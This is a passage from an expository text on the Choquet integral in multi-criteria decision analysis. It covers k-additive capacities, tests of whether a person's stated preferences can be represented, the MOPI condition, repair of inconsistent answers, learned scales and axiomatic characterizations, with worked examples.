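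These guarantees cover the worst case over all possible options and all the ways a person might divide them. Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani stress that some learning methods with a very high or even infinite VC dimension predict well in practice, at least if they penalise complicated solutions. The lower bound also depends on invented options that are perfect on half of the criteria and neutral on the rest, as few real options are. However, the bounds assume that the scales are known, and they concern only predictions. Two capacities can divide nearly all real options in the same way and still differ in which criteria interact, so a sample large enough for good predictions may be too small to establish an interaction.

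Experience, like the theory, supports limiting interaction to small groups. Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani report in their work on 2-additive classifiers that the full flexibility of a general capacity is rarely needed and often leads to overfitting. Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral*, expect k = 2 or 3 to suffice in most cases. They add that going from k = 1 to k = 2 often brings the largest improvement, since pairs can indirectly capture some larger interactions. But even 54 masses are a lot to learn from one person's answers.

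### What the restriction costs

A restricted model can represent fewer preferences. To find out how many fewer, Meyer and Pirlot (2012), in *On the expressiveness of the additive value function and the Choquet integral*, drew the scores of 4 to 10 options on 3 to 8 criteria at random between 0 and 1 and put the options in a random order. They then used linear programming to check which models could reproduce the order. The larger cases had 50 sets of options with 3,000 orders each. These are some of the percentages of orders that each model could represent:

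| Options | Criteria | Weighted sum | 2-additive Choquet | 3-additive Choquet | Additive value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 35.0 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 33.9 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 80.9 |
| 8 | 6 | 6.7 | 34.3 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 56.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 |

Interactions between pairs of criteria add a great deal to a weighted sum. Interactions among three criteria add little when there are few options, but they add 14.5 percentage points with eight options and six criteria. They also make the computation harder. With eight criteria, up to almost a third of the 3-additive trials hit the three-minute time limit.

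The additive value function succeeds even though it allows no interaction, partly because the comparison favours it. It could use any increasing scale on each criterion, whereas the Choquet integrals had to use the random numbers as scores. Random scores also practically never coincide, so no two options share a level on any criterion, and the orders cannot contradict independence in the direct way that the dean's do.

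Many of the failures would also occur with any model that rewards higher scores. With ten options and six criteria, 41.9% of the random orders placed some option below another that was worse on every criterion. Of the remaining orders, the additive function could represent 98%, the 3-additive integral 46%, the 2-additive integral 26% and the weighted sum about 1%. If a model can fit 98% of random orders, we learn very little from its fit to a real one. Meyer and Pirlot suggest that a less expressive model, such as the 2-additive integral, may be the better choice when information is scarce.

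In a second experiment, Meyer and Pirlot used only orders that violate independence. Each set of options included two pairs like the dean's, with a shared level within each pair, and the order reversed the preference from one pair to the other. The additive function cannot represent any such order. The 2-additive integral could represent 16.5% of them with four options and eight criteria, but only 3.5% with ten options and six criteria, where the 3-additive integral could represent 5.8%. Meyer and Pirlot advise caution with these figures because their procedure does not sample all violations of independence evenly. The reversals were also arbitrary, and the preferences of a person who reverses them for a reason, as the dean does, may be much easier to represent.

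Someone who only wants the best option may need interaction less than someone who wants a full ranking. Lust, in *Choquet integral versus weighted sum in multicriteria decision contexts*, gives an example in which interaction is still necessary. Three options score (18, 10, 10), (10, 18, 10) and (10, 10, 18), and a more balanced one scores (14, 12, 11). The balanced option can never win under a weighted sum, because it gets at most 10 plus 7 times the largest weight, while one of the other three gets 10 plus 8 times that weight. A 2-additive capacity with a mass of 1/3 on each pair of criteria puts the balanced option first, with 11.33 against 10 for each of the others.

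To measure how often this happens, Lust drew general capacities at random and computed the probability that the best option under such a capacity could not be the best under any weighted sum. This probability depends on the options available. For the sets most favourable to the Choquet integral, it is 0.25 with two criteria, 0.44 with three, 0.66 with four, 0.87 with five and 0.98 with six. These sets contain, for each criterion, one option that scores very well on that criterion alone, plus options whose total score is slightly lower but spread evenly over several criteria.

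The probability falls quickly for less favourable sets of options. With six criteria, six options that a weighted sum could select and 400 that it could not, the probability was 0.91. Adding one more selectable option lowered it to 0.43. Lust concludes that the Choquet integral should be used with care when there are at least four criteria and a weighted sum can select some of the options, unless there are also many that it cannot select. Since the experiment used general, random capacities, the probabilities do not show how often a weighted sum would be unable to select a real person's favourite, or how much of the Choquet integral's advantage would remain with k = 2.

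### Other ways to restrict a capacity

Limiting the size of groups is only one way to save parameters. The alternatives make different assumptions about the criteria, and their savings for ten criteria look like this:

| Restriction | Assumption | Values to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Only the number of criteria in a group matters | 9 |
| p-symmetric, two classes of five | Criteria in the same class are interchangeable | 34 |
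| Distorted additive weights | One curve turns a group's summed weight into its capacity | 9, plus the curve |
| 2-maxitive | No group weighs more than its heaviest single criterion or pair | 55 |
| Hierarchy, two branches of five | Branches interact only through their overall scores | 62 |

With a symmetric capacity, the Choquet integral is an ordered weighted average, which suits a jury whose members should all count equally. A p-symmetric capacity relaxes this symmetry by dividing the criteria into p classes, so that a group's weight depends on how many criteria it contains from each class.

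Distorted additive weights are an example of what Mayag and colleagues call decomposable capacities, in which a fixed rule computes a group's weight from the weights of its members. Every pair of criteria is complementary if the distortion curve gets steeper throughout, and substitutable if it gets flatter throughout. Distorted weights therefore cannot easily represent the preferences of a person for whom some pairs are complementary and others substitutable.

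Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier use k-maxitive capacities with the Sugeno integral. This integral combines scores and weights only by taking minima and maxima, so it needs only their order. In a k-maxitive capacity, every group of more than k criteria has a smaller subgroup with the same weight, so some group of at most k criteria has the full weight of 1. With k = 2, an option that is perfect on the one or two criteria in such a group gets the highest possible value, however bad it is on the others.

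A hierarchy first combines the criteria within each branch, such as those about cost, and then combines the branch scores. Each step can use a small Choquet integral, and neural networks can learn such hierarchies from data. The result need not be a Choquet integral of the original criteria, which would use the same weights whenever the scores have the same order. Suppose the value is the average of the first two scores or the third score, whichever is higher. If the first two scores are 1 and 0, the value is their average when the third score is 0.4 but the third score when it is 0.6, although the order of the three scores is the same. Someone also has to assign the criteria to branches, and two criteria that interact strongly cause problems if they are in different branches.

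### Setting a 2-additive capacity by hand

The 2-additive form has few enough parameters that an expert can set them directly. For example, Tanboga (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Composite Endpoint Analysis via the Choquet Integral*, proposes a single measure of benefit for cardiology trials, which must often combine deaths, hospital stays and laboratory values. Each patient is scored on six components, and a 2-additive capacity is used to combine the scores. The weights are 0.25 for survival time, 0.20 for time without a nonfatal event, 0.18 for the burden of repeated events, 0.12 for the time of the last event, 0.15 for a biomarker and 0.10 for being alive at the end. Only four of the 15 pairs interact. Survival time overlaps with being alive (−0.05) and with event-free time (−0.03), while the two measures of repeated events complement each other (0.03), as do the biomarker and being alive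 (0.02).

Tanboga tested the method on simulated trials. With 500 patients per arm and a moderate benefit on every component, the method detected the benefit in 96.4% of trials. The Win Ratio, which compares pairs of patients on deaths before other events, detected it in 89.2%, and the usual analysis of time to first event in 63.6%. Not much of this advantage is due to interaction. In a sensitivity check with the same kind of benefit, the interactions raised the detection rate from 76% to 83%, whereas replacing a simple count of repeated events with the two measures of their timing raised it from 82.7% to 96.4%.

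## When stated comparisons can be represented if the scales are known

There may be no capacity that fits a person's comparisons. This problem does not arise when an expert sets the capacity by hand, because the expert can choose any weights that respect monotonicity.

If the scales are known, every comparison is a linear condition on the capacity, so a linear programme settles the question. A set of comparisons is representable if some capacity meets all of these conditions. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022), in *On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria*, test for this by finding the largest number ε such that

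- U(x) − U(y) ≥ ε whenever the person strictly prefers x to y,
- U(x) − U(y) = 0 whenever the person is indifferent between x and y,
- μ(S ∪ {i}) ≥ μ(S) for every group S and every criterion i outside it,
- μ(∅) = 0 and μ(N) = 1.

Here ε is the smallest margin by which a preferred option beats its rival. Linear programmes cannot contain strict inequalities, so the programme maximises this margin instead. If the largest possible ε is positive, the comparisons are representable. If it is zero, a capacity can avoid reversing any strict preference, but only by turning at least one into a tie. The conditions may also have no solution with ε ≥ 0, for example because the indifferences are incompatible. Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues check for this first, with a programme that lets each comparison fail by some amount and minimises the sum of these amounts.

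With twelve criteria, the test has 4,094 unknown weights and 24,564 monotonicity conditions, not counting the requirement that no single criterion has a negative weight. An ordinary solver can still handle this. To test for a k-additive capacity, one adds the linear condition that all groups of more than k criteria have zero mass. The programme can also include statements about the criteria. In *About the Choquet integral as an aggregator in the framework of MCDA*, Marichal and Roubens use partial rankings of the criteria and of the interactions between pairs alongside a partial ranking of options. Because Shapley importances and interaction indices are linear in the capacity, a statement such as "experience matters more than age" adds one linear inequality.

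Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues apply the test to a manager who is hiring a young employee. Five of the candidates have these scores out of 10:

| Candidate | Education | Experience | Age | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Bernard | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Charles | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Germaine | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Irene | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The manager prefers Charles to Bernard and Germaine to Arthur, and is indifferent between Charles and Irene. The largest possible margin is 3.8, so these answers are representable. One capacity that reaches this margin values Germaine at 9.8, Charles and Irene at 9, Arthur at 6 and Bernard at 3. The indifference keeps the margin from being larger. Irene scores 10 for experience, so her value is at least ten times the weight of experience alone. Charles's value cannot exceed 9 unless education has some weight by itself, and giving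 it any would help Arthur more than Germaine. Experience alone can therefore weigh at most 0.9 without reducing the margin. A margin of 3.8 is large on a ten-point scale, but three answers can hardly determine 14 weights, and many other capacities also fit them.

### Proving that no capacity fits

When the comparisons are not representable, some combination of them proves it. By Farkas' lemma, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them up to get a contradiction, such as 0 > 0. (Equalities may also have negative multipliers.) The multipliers are a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver. The argument that no weighted sum fits the dean's preferences for B over A and C over D was such a certificate. One preference requires language to weigh more than statistics, the other requires the reverse, and the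 two inequalities add up to 0 > 0.

The Choquet integral can represent those two preferences, but Bouyssou and colleagues give the dean four more students:

| Subject | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Statistics | 16 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Language | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The dean applies the same rule as before, and so prefers F, who has the better language mark, to E, and G, who has the better statistics mark, to H. If the marks serve as scores, the values are

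- U(E) = 7 + 7μ(MS) + 2μ(S),
- U(F) = 8 + 6μ(MS) + μ(S),
- U(G) = 7 + 2μ(MS) + 7μ(S),
- U(H) = 8 + μ(MS) + 6μ(S).

F is preferred to E only if μ(MS) + μ(S) < 1, and G is preferred to H only if μ(MS) + μ(S) > 1, so no capacity satisfies both. In the linear programme, the two margins are 1 minus this sum and this sum minus 1, so the smaller margin is never above 0. The best capacities make the sum 1 and leave both pairs tied. The certificate gives each preference a multiplier of 1, because the two margins add up to 0.

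The reason is that the four students are comonotone. Each has their best mark in statistics and their worst in language, so the Choquet integral computes a weighted sum with the same weights for all four. The marks of F and G add up to 23 in mathematics, 31 in statistics and 15 in language, and so do the marks of E and H. Because the integral is additive on comonotone options, U(F) + U(G) must equal U(E) + U(H) whatever the weights are, but the dean's preferences require the first sum to be larger.

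Mathematics was the best subject for A and B, with a mark of 16, and the worst for C and D, with a mark of 6, so the weights of the other subjects could change. When the mark falls from 14 to 9, mathematics stays in the middle and the weights stay the same. The dean's rule depends on whether a student is good at mathematics in absolute terms, but the Choquet integral can change its weights only when the mathematics mark passes one of the student's other marks.

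Changing the scales can help, for instance by giving a mark of 14 in mathematics a score of 16 while leaving the score for a 14 in the other subjects unchanged. Considering larger groups of criteria would not help, because the argument already allows any capacity.

### Comparisons of binary options

Comparisons of binary options are much easier to analyse because the value of a binary option is a single weight of the capacity. Below, {2, 3} stands both for a group of criteria and for the binary option that is satisfactory on exactly these criteria. A preference for {2, 3} over {1} then means only that μ({2, 3}) > μ({1}).

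Such statements can contradict one another through monotonicity. Suppose a person prefers {1} to {2, 3} and {2} to {1, 4}. The two statements have no option in common, but they form a chain,

{1} ≻ {2, 3} ⊇ {2} ≻ {1, 4} ⊇ {1},

where ≻ is a stated preference and ⊇ means that the first option is satisfactory on everything the second is, and so must be at least as good. The chain returns to its starting point, although the value falls twice along the way. A chain like this is a strict cycle. Each of its steps is a strict preference, an indifference or a monotonicity step, and at least one is a strict preference.

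Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues prove that when a person compares any number of binary options and strictly prefers at least one to another, a Choquet integral can represent the comparisons if and only if they form no strict cycle when combined with monotonicity. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2020) had already proved this for people who state no indifferences, in *Necessary and Possible Interaction Between Criteria in a General Choquet Integral Model*.

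If a capacity represents the comparisons, they cannot contain a strict cycle. The value never rises along a chain and falls at every strict preference, so a strict cycle would make some option worth less than itself.

To prove the other direction, we build a capacity. We draw an arrow from each binary option to every option that it must equal or beat, with arrows both ways for an indifference. If indifferences and monotonicity steps lead from one option to another and back, the two must have the same value, so we merge them into one class. No class contains a strict preference, because that would create a strict cycle. For the same reason, following arrows between classes never leads back to the starting class.

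The classes can therefore be arranged in layers. Layer 0 contains the only class with no arrow to any other, which is the class of the neutral option. Layer 1 contains the classes that have no outgoing arrows once layer 0 is removed, and so on up to layer m, which contains the option that is satisfactory on every criterion. Each group in layer ℓ gets the weight ℓ/m, so the empty group has weight 0 and the full set has weight 1. Adding a criterion never moves a group to a lower layer, so these weights form a capacity. The capacity reproduces every answer because indifferent options are in the same layer and a preferred option is in a higher layer than the one it was compared with.

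Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues give an example with four criteria. The person prefers {2} to {1, 3}, {2, 3} to {1}, and {2, 3, 4} to {1, 2, 3}, and is indifferent between {1, 4} and {2, 3}. These answers produce eight layers:

| Layer | Binary options | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 |
| 6 | {2, 3, 4} | 6/7 |
| 5 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} | 5/7 |
| 4 | {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} | 4/7 |
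| 3 | {2} | 3/7 |
| 2 | {1, 3}, {3, 4} | 2/7 |
| 1 | {1}, {3}, {4} | 1/7 |
| 0 | ∅ | 0 |

The preference for {2} over {1, 3} moves {2} above the other single criteria, and every set that contains criterion 2 also moves up. The indifference moves {1, 4} from layer 2 to layer 4. Any increasing sequence of weights would represent the answers equally well. Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues use powers of 2n, so each layer here weighs eight times as much as the one below. This choice affects the signs of the interactions.

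The theorem also means that comparisons of binary options are a poor test of the Choquet integral. It can represent the comparisons of anyone who is consistent and always likes an extra satisfactory criterion. The multilinear model can too, since it gives binary options the same values. Two binary options are comonotone only if one option's group of satisfactory criteria contains the other's, and then monotonicity determines which option is at least as good. A contradiction like the one among students E to H can arise only with options that have intermediate scores.

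### What a 2-additive capacity adds

With k = 2, an interviewer needs to ask only about binary options that are satisfactory on at most two criteria. Even if a person's comparisons of these options contain no strict cycle, there may be no 2-additive capacity that can represent their preferences.

Mayag and colleagues give an example with three criteria, in which a person is indifferent between {1, 2} and {3} and between {1, 3} and {2}, and finds {1} better than the neutral option. Someone choosing a flat could plausibly give these answers if criterion 1 is a nearby bus stop, criterion 2 a metro station and criterion 3 a tram line. They may find the metro and the tram equally useful and have no use for the bus if either is available, but still prefer a flat with only a bus stop to one with none of the three.

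Monotonicity and the two indifferences give

μ({1, 2}) ≥ μ({2}) = μ({1, 3}) ≥ μ({3}) = μ({1, 2}),

so all four weights are equal. Call them c. In a 2-additive capacity, adding criterion 1 to the group {2, 3} changes its weight by m_1 + m_12 + m_13. Writing the masses as differences of weights turns the condition that this change is not negative into

μ({1, 2}) + μ({1, 3}) ≥ μ({1}) + μ({2}) + μ({3}).

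The left side is 2c and the right side is μ({1}) + 2c, so criterion 1 must have a weight of zero. But the person finds it better than nothing.

A general capacity has no such difficulty:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The difference comes from the masses. The bus stop has a mass of 0.2 by itself, and its pairs with the metro and the tram each have a mass of −0.2, so it adds nothing to a flat that has only one of them. If the flat has both, a 2-additive capacity subtracts the overlap twice, and the bus stop makes the flat worse by 0.2. The general capacity corrects this with a mass of 0.4 on all three criteria together. The answers do not determine the size of the correction, because {2, 3} could have any weight from 0.5 to 1. With a weight of 1, the bus stop would add nothing to a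 flat that has both.

Mayag and colleagues turn the example into a general condition, which they call MOPI, for "monotonicity of preferential information". Call two binary options tied if the person is indifferent between them or if a chain of indifferences and monotonicity steps leads from each to the other. Take any criterion i and two others, j and k. The condition has three cases:

| First tie | Second tie | Criterion that must be worthless |
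|---|---|---|
| {i, j} with {j} | {i, k} with {k} | i |
| {i, j} with {i} | {i, k} with {k} | j |
| {i, j} with {j} | {i, k} with {i} | k |

"Worthless" means that no chain containing a strict preference leads from that criterion's binary option down to the neutral option. All three cases come from the inequality above with i, j and k in place of 1, 2 and 3. The two ties make the left side equal to the sum of two of the three terms on the right, so the third term must be zero. The person with the bus stop violates the first case.

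Comparisons of binary options with at most two satisfactory criteria can be represented by a 2-additive Choquet integral exactly when they form no strict cycle and every triple of criteria satisfies MOPI. As before, this theorem assumes at least one strict preference. *A characterization of the 2-additive Choquet integral* (Mayag, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2008) proved an earlier version, whose MOPI condition covered all groups of three or more criteria. The later proof shows that triples are enough. Ten criteria give 120 triples, each with three choices of i and three cases, so a program has to check 1,080 patterns. If the person also compares options with more than two satisfactory criteria, a 2-additive capacity has to meet further conditions, and the linear programme is needed to check whether one exists.

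Mayag and colleagues interpret the first case as a statement about importance. They argue that if i adds nothing to j, then i is much less important than j, and if it adds nothing to k either, it is much less important than both and so very unimportant. But the bus stop example suggests that a criterion can also add nothing to either of two others because it is a substitute for both, and then it may be valuable when they are absent. MOPI is better understood as a limitation of 2-additive capacities than as a requirement of consistency.

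### Why strict preferences cannot violate MOPI

If the person states no indifferences, only a cycle that includes a strict preference could tie {i, j} with {i}. The first part of the theorem already excludes such cycles, so the condition adds no further restriction. Mayag and colleagues conclude that a 2-additive capacity can represent strict preferences whenever they form no strict cycle.

This follows from the layers, because without ties every pair is in a higher layer than either of its members. If the options in layer ℓ have weights proportional to 2^ℓ and the neutral option has weight 0, each pair weighs at least twice as much as either member, and so at least as much as the two together. No mass is therefore negative, which guarantees monotonicity for groups of every size. Dividing all the masses by their sum makes the total 1.

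Suppose, for example, that the person slightly prefers {1, 2} to {3} and {1, 3} to {2}, instead of being indifferent. The three single criteria are now in layer 1 and the three pairs in layer 2. Each pair weighs exactly twice as much as a single criterion, so the pairs' masses are zero. These two slight changes in the answers therefore lead to a weighted sum with equal weights, which needs no interaction between criteria.

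This happens because a strict preference carries no information about its strength. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives

[μ({1, 2}) − μ({3})] + [μ({1, 3}) − μ({2})] ≥ μ({1}).

With a 2-additive capacity, the options in both pairs can be nearly equal in value only if the bus stop is worth almost nothing. If it is worth 0.2, the differences within the two pairs must add up to at least 0.2. An analyst who has only comparisons cannot detect a violation of this limit, because larger differences or a smaller value for the bus stop would fit the same answers. A 2-additive capacity may therefore reproduce all the answers but misrepresent how close the options are.

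Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues also expect exact indifference to be much less frequent than strict preference, unless someone designs options to be equally good. An interviewer who wants to know whether k = 2 is adequate would have to design such options, for example by adjusting one option until the person cannot choose between it and another.

### Repairing inconsistent comparisons

If the comparisons are not representable, one remedy is to drop as few of them as possible. Labreuche and Grabisch, in *Use of the GAI model in multi-criteria decision making*, develop this for the GAI (generalized additive independence) model, which adds up separate functions of small groups of criteria. The method carries over to any model whose conditions are linear. Each statement P that the person is willing to give up gets a switch e_P that is 0 or 1, and the condition U(x) − U(y) ≥ 0 becomes

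U(x) − U(y) + M e_P ≥ 0,

where M is larger than any possible difference in value. With the switch at 1, the condition always holds, so the statement no longer matters. Minimising the number of switches at 1 gives the smallest repair. Because the switches must be whole numbers, this is harder to compute than an ordinary linear programme.

The smallest repair may not be the one the person would choose, so Labreuche and Grabisch add a condition that rules out the repair just found, solve the problem again, and repeat until they have several alternatives. They also use Farkas' lemma to explain a chosen repair. For each statement the repair removes, they look for the smallest set of remaining statements that contradicts it. For students E to H, the explanation for dropping the preference for F over E would be the preference for G over H.

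One of their examples has four criteria. An option that is satisfactory on all of them should have a value of at least 1. The option that is satisfactory on none and the four options that lack exactly one criterion should each have a value of at most 0. The model has functions for the single criteria, for four of the pairs and for the group {1, 3, 4}, but none for all four criteria together. These ratings conflict because at least one function must contribute to the value of the fully satisfactory option, and that function contributes as much to an option that lacks only a criterion outside its group. The algorithm finds two repairs that withdraw a single rating. One withdraws the rating of the fully satisfactory option. The other withdraws the rating of the option that lacks criterion 2, so that the function for {1, 3, 4} can supply the whole value of the fully satisfactory option. The next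 three repairs each withdraw two ratings.

The person's six ratings are consistent, so none of these repairs corrects a mistake on their part. Someone who values an option by its worst score would give these ratings, and the minimum, which is a Choquet integral, reproduces all six. The choice of groups caused the problem. Before asking someone to retract an answer, it is worth checking whether a less restricted model can accommodate it.

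For students E to H the capacity is already unrestricted, so if the marks are kept as scores, the dean's preferences have to change. The dean can withdraw either preference or declare a tie within both pairs. Replacing just one preference with a tie would not help, because a tie between E and F makes μ(MS) + μ(S) equal to 1 and therefore ties G and H as well.

Changing an answer can also create new contradictions. Mayag, Grabisch and Labreuche (2011) study this for 2-additive capacities and binary options in *Dealing with inconsistencies in the representation of ordinal information*. To remove a strict cycle, they suggest that the person withdraw each of its strict preferences or replace that preference with an indifference. Withdrawing one preference is enough to break a given cycle, but replacing one with an indifference leaves the cycle strict if it contains another strict preference.

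A violation of MOPI offers more choices. The two ties imply that some criterion is worthless, while a chain with at least one strict preference makes it better than nothing. Mayag and colleagues compare three ways out:

- The person can weaken to indifference, or withdraw, every strict preference on the chains from that criterion to the neutral option.
- The person can reverse those preferences.
- The person can break one of the two ties.

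Only the first of these changes is safe. Suppose the person is indifferent between {1, 2} and {1}, between {1, 3} and {3}, and between {2, 4} and {2}, and prefers {2} to {4}. By the second case of MOPI, criterion 2 must be worthless, but it is better than criterion 4, which is at least as good as nothing. Reversing the preference gives {4} ≻ {2} ~ {2, 4} ⊇ {4}, where ~ means indifference, which is a strict cycle. In another example from the same paper, breaking a tie makes criterion 4 better than criterion 3, although two other ties already imply that criterion 4 is worthless.

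Weakening a preference can also create new ties, but Mayag and colleagues prove that these never cause a new violation. Any new tie lies on a chain that starts from the criterion under repair. If the tie made some other criterion worthless while a strict preference still made that criterion better than nothing, the chain would make the criterion under repair better than nothing too, which the repair has ruled out. Their algorithm checks for strict cycles first and then for violations of MOPI, and each repair reduces the number of inconsistencies. The electronics company Thales has built the algorithm into its decision software, MYRIAD.

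"Safe" here means only that the answers are consistent. In the example of the flats, the person using this method would either declare the bus stop worthless or not say whether it is better than no transport at all. Either change would make the answers fit a 2-additive capacity, but it would discard a preference that a capacity with a mass on all three criteria can represent.

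## When the scales must be learned as well

No capacity can represent the dean's preferences about students E to H if a mark of 14 gets a score of 14 in every subject. A capacity can represent them if the analyst can also choose the scales, but no choice of scales and capacity can represent some other preferences.

### Comparing scores across criteria

The Choquet integral needs commensurate scales because it sorts an option's scores. *Conjoint Measurement and the Sugeno Integral* explains that in an additive function, adding 5 to every rent score but not to the size scores leaves the ranking of options unchanged, so saying that the rent score is higher than the size score is meaningless.

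For Bouyssou and colleagues, scales are commensurate if u_i(x_i) ≥ u_j(x_j) exactly when the person considers level x_i on criterion i at least as good as level x_j on criterion j. Such judgements can be hard. Angilella, Corrente and Greco (2018), in *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model*, give the example of a car buyer who must decide whether a top speed of 200 km/h is as valuable as a price of 35,000 euros. Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, uses the analogy of a project manager, who can compare the progress of workers doing quite different tasks if the project has common milestones and each worker's achievements correspond to them.

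Most applications assume commensurate scales, often by using marks, star ratings or rescaled measurements as scores. This assumption can make reasonable preferences look inconsistent.

### Scoring a 14 in mathematics as 16

Bouyssou and colleagues reconcile the dean's preferences for F over E and for G over H by changing a single score. A mark of 14 in mathematics now scores 16, and all the other marks of these four students keep their face value. The preference for F over E then requires

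2μ(MS) − μ(M) < 1,

while the preference for G over H still requires μ(MS) + μ(S) > 1. Weights of 0.6 for mathematics, for statistics and for the two together satisfy both conditions:

| Student | Mathematics score | Statistics score | Language score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 16 | 16 | 7 | 12.4 |
| F | 16 | 15 | 8 | 12.8 |
| G | 9 | 16 | 7 | 12.4 |
| H | 9 | 15 | 8 | 12.2 |

The change works because mathematics is now F's best subject, so the four students are no longer comonotone. With suitable weights, any score above 15 would work. But the new score must apply to mathematics alone, because if all three subjects share one scale, the students stay comonotone whatever its shape, and the contradiction remains.

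These weights also fit the dean's first two preferences. If language weighs 0.4 and language with either science weighs 1, the integral is the same as the repaired function from the first section, which counts only the better of the two science scores. One function therefore reproduces all four preferences if a 14 in mathematics is as good as a 16 in statistics. That is plausible if the mathematics examiners mark more severely, but the dean has not said so, and the analyst chose the scale because it fits the preferences.

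### Preferences that no scales can represent

Bouyssou and colleagues also construct preferences that defeat every choice of scales and capacity. Their first example has two criteria with six levels each. Number the levels from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), and write (1, 5) for the option with level 1 on the first criterion and level 5 on the second. The person's answers form two groups:

- (1, 5) ~ (2, 4) and (3, 4) ~ (1, 6), but the person is not indifferent between (3, 5) and (2, 6).
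- (4, 2) ~ (5, 1) and (6, 1) ~ (4, 3), but the person is not indifferent between (6, 2) and (5, 3).

Neither group fits an additive function. In the first group, the two indifferences mean that

v_1(1) + v_2(5) = v_1(2) + v_2(4) and v_1(3) + v_2(4) = v_1(1) + v_2(6).

Adding these equations and cancelling v_1(1) and v_2(4) gives v_1(3) + v_2(5) = v_1(2) + v_2(6), so the person should also be indifferent between (3, 5) and (2, 6). This requirement is called the Thomsen condition, and the second group violates it in the same way.

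With two criteria, a Choquet integral consists of two weighted sums, one for options whose first score is higher and one for options whose second score is higher. Each group must therefore contain options of both kinds, since otherwise a single weighted sum would have to violate the Thomsen condition. The first group uses levels 1 to 3 of the first criterion and levels 4 to 6 of the second. If u_2(4) were at least u_1(3), the second score would be at least as high as the first in all six options, so u_1(3) must exceed u_2(4). By the same reasoning, the second group requires u_2(3) to exceed u_1(4). But scores never fall as levels rise, so

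u_1(4) ≥ u_1(3) > u_2(4) ≥ u_2(3) > u_1(4),

which is impossible. On a chart with one criterion on each axis, the options with equal scores lie along a rising line, and the weights change only there. The line would have to pass through both the upper left and the lower right of the chart, which a rising line cannot do.

The second example has three criteria and needs only strict preferences. It uses two combinations of levels on criteria 2 and 3, (y_2, y_3) and (z_2, z_3), and eleven increasing levels of criterion 1. When both options have the lowest of these levels on criterion 1, the person prefers the option with the y levels to the one with the z levels. The preference reverses at each higher level.

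The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. The scores of y_2, y_3, z_2 and z_3 divide the number line into at most five intervals. Eleven scores on criterion 1 fall into these intervals, so at least one interval contains three consecutive scores. Within an interval, the order of the scores is fixed and so are the weights, which makes the difference in value between the two options a linear function of the score on criterion 1. A linear function cannot be positive, then negative, then positive again, or the reverse.

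Five alternating comparisons are already too many. Criterion 1 has the same weight in both options when its score is below the other four scores or above all of them, so the difference in value is constant in these two outer intervals. The difference can change sign at most once in each of the three inner intervals, which allows at most four alternating preferences. The dean's rule requires only one reversal, at the point where a student becomes good at mathematics.

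### When two criteria leave too much freedom

Bouyssou and colleagues also prove a positive result for two criteria and finitely many options. If no option dominates another, so that each option in any pair is better on one criterion, a Choquet integral can represent any consistent comparisons of the options.

The proof gives each criterion a weight of 1/3, so that an option's value is two thirds of its lower score plus one third of its higher score. It then adjusts the scales. Suppose, for example, that a person likes a medium-sized flat best, a small cheap one second and a large expensive one least:

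| Flat | Size score | Economy score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.97 |
| Medium | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| Large | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.93 |

Larger flats score higher for size and cheaper flats score higher for economy, as they should. No two flats share a level on either criterion, so one can adjust a flat's value slightly without affecting the values of the others, and any other ranking is just as easy to produce.

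However, an additive function can produce the same ranking without any interaction. With size scores of 1, 2 and 3 and economy scores of 3.1, 2.2 and 1, the totals are 4.1, 4.2 and 4. The same construction works for any number of such options. So when no two options share a level, free scales can explain almost any ranking, and a good fit is not evidence of interaction. Comparisons like the dean's are more informative because each pair of students shares a mark.

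### Axioms for complete preferences

The examples concern finite sets of answers. Axioms characterise the complete preferences, over all possible options, that a Choquet integral can represent.

The task is easier if all criteria share one scale, as with bets that pay money in different states of the world. The payoffs then show directly whether two bets are comonotone, because 100 euros is better than 50 in every state. Under expected utility theory, mixing two bets with the same third bet never reverses the preference between them. Schmeidler requires this only if all three bets are comonotone. This weaker condition is the preference counterpart of comonotonic additivity, the property that characterises the integral as a function of scores. Couceiro and Marichal (2011) mention another such property, horizontal min-additivity: if every score of an option is cut at the same height, the values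 of the two resulting parts add up to the value of the option.

Neither approach works directly for a car's colour and fuel consumption, because without scales we cannot tell which of the two is better. Timonin (2018) solves this problem in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* by deriving the order of the scores from the preferences.

If a flat's size score is at least as high as its rent score, it stays so when the size improves and the rent worsens, with everything else unchanged. Trade-offs between size and rent are then additive, because no group that contains both criteria has its lowest score on size. If instead the size worsens and the rent improves, the two scores may cross, and the trade-offs may stop being additive if the criteria interact. A failure of additivity in one direction therefore shows which score was higher initially. Timonin's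 central axiom requires trade-offs to be additive in at least one direction for every option and every pair of criteria. The two-criteria example above violates this axiom at the option (4, 3), where additivity fails in both directions.

The full list of axioms is:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive. |
| Weak separability | A level that is strictly better than another in one option is never worse in any other option. |
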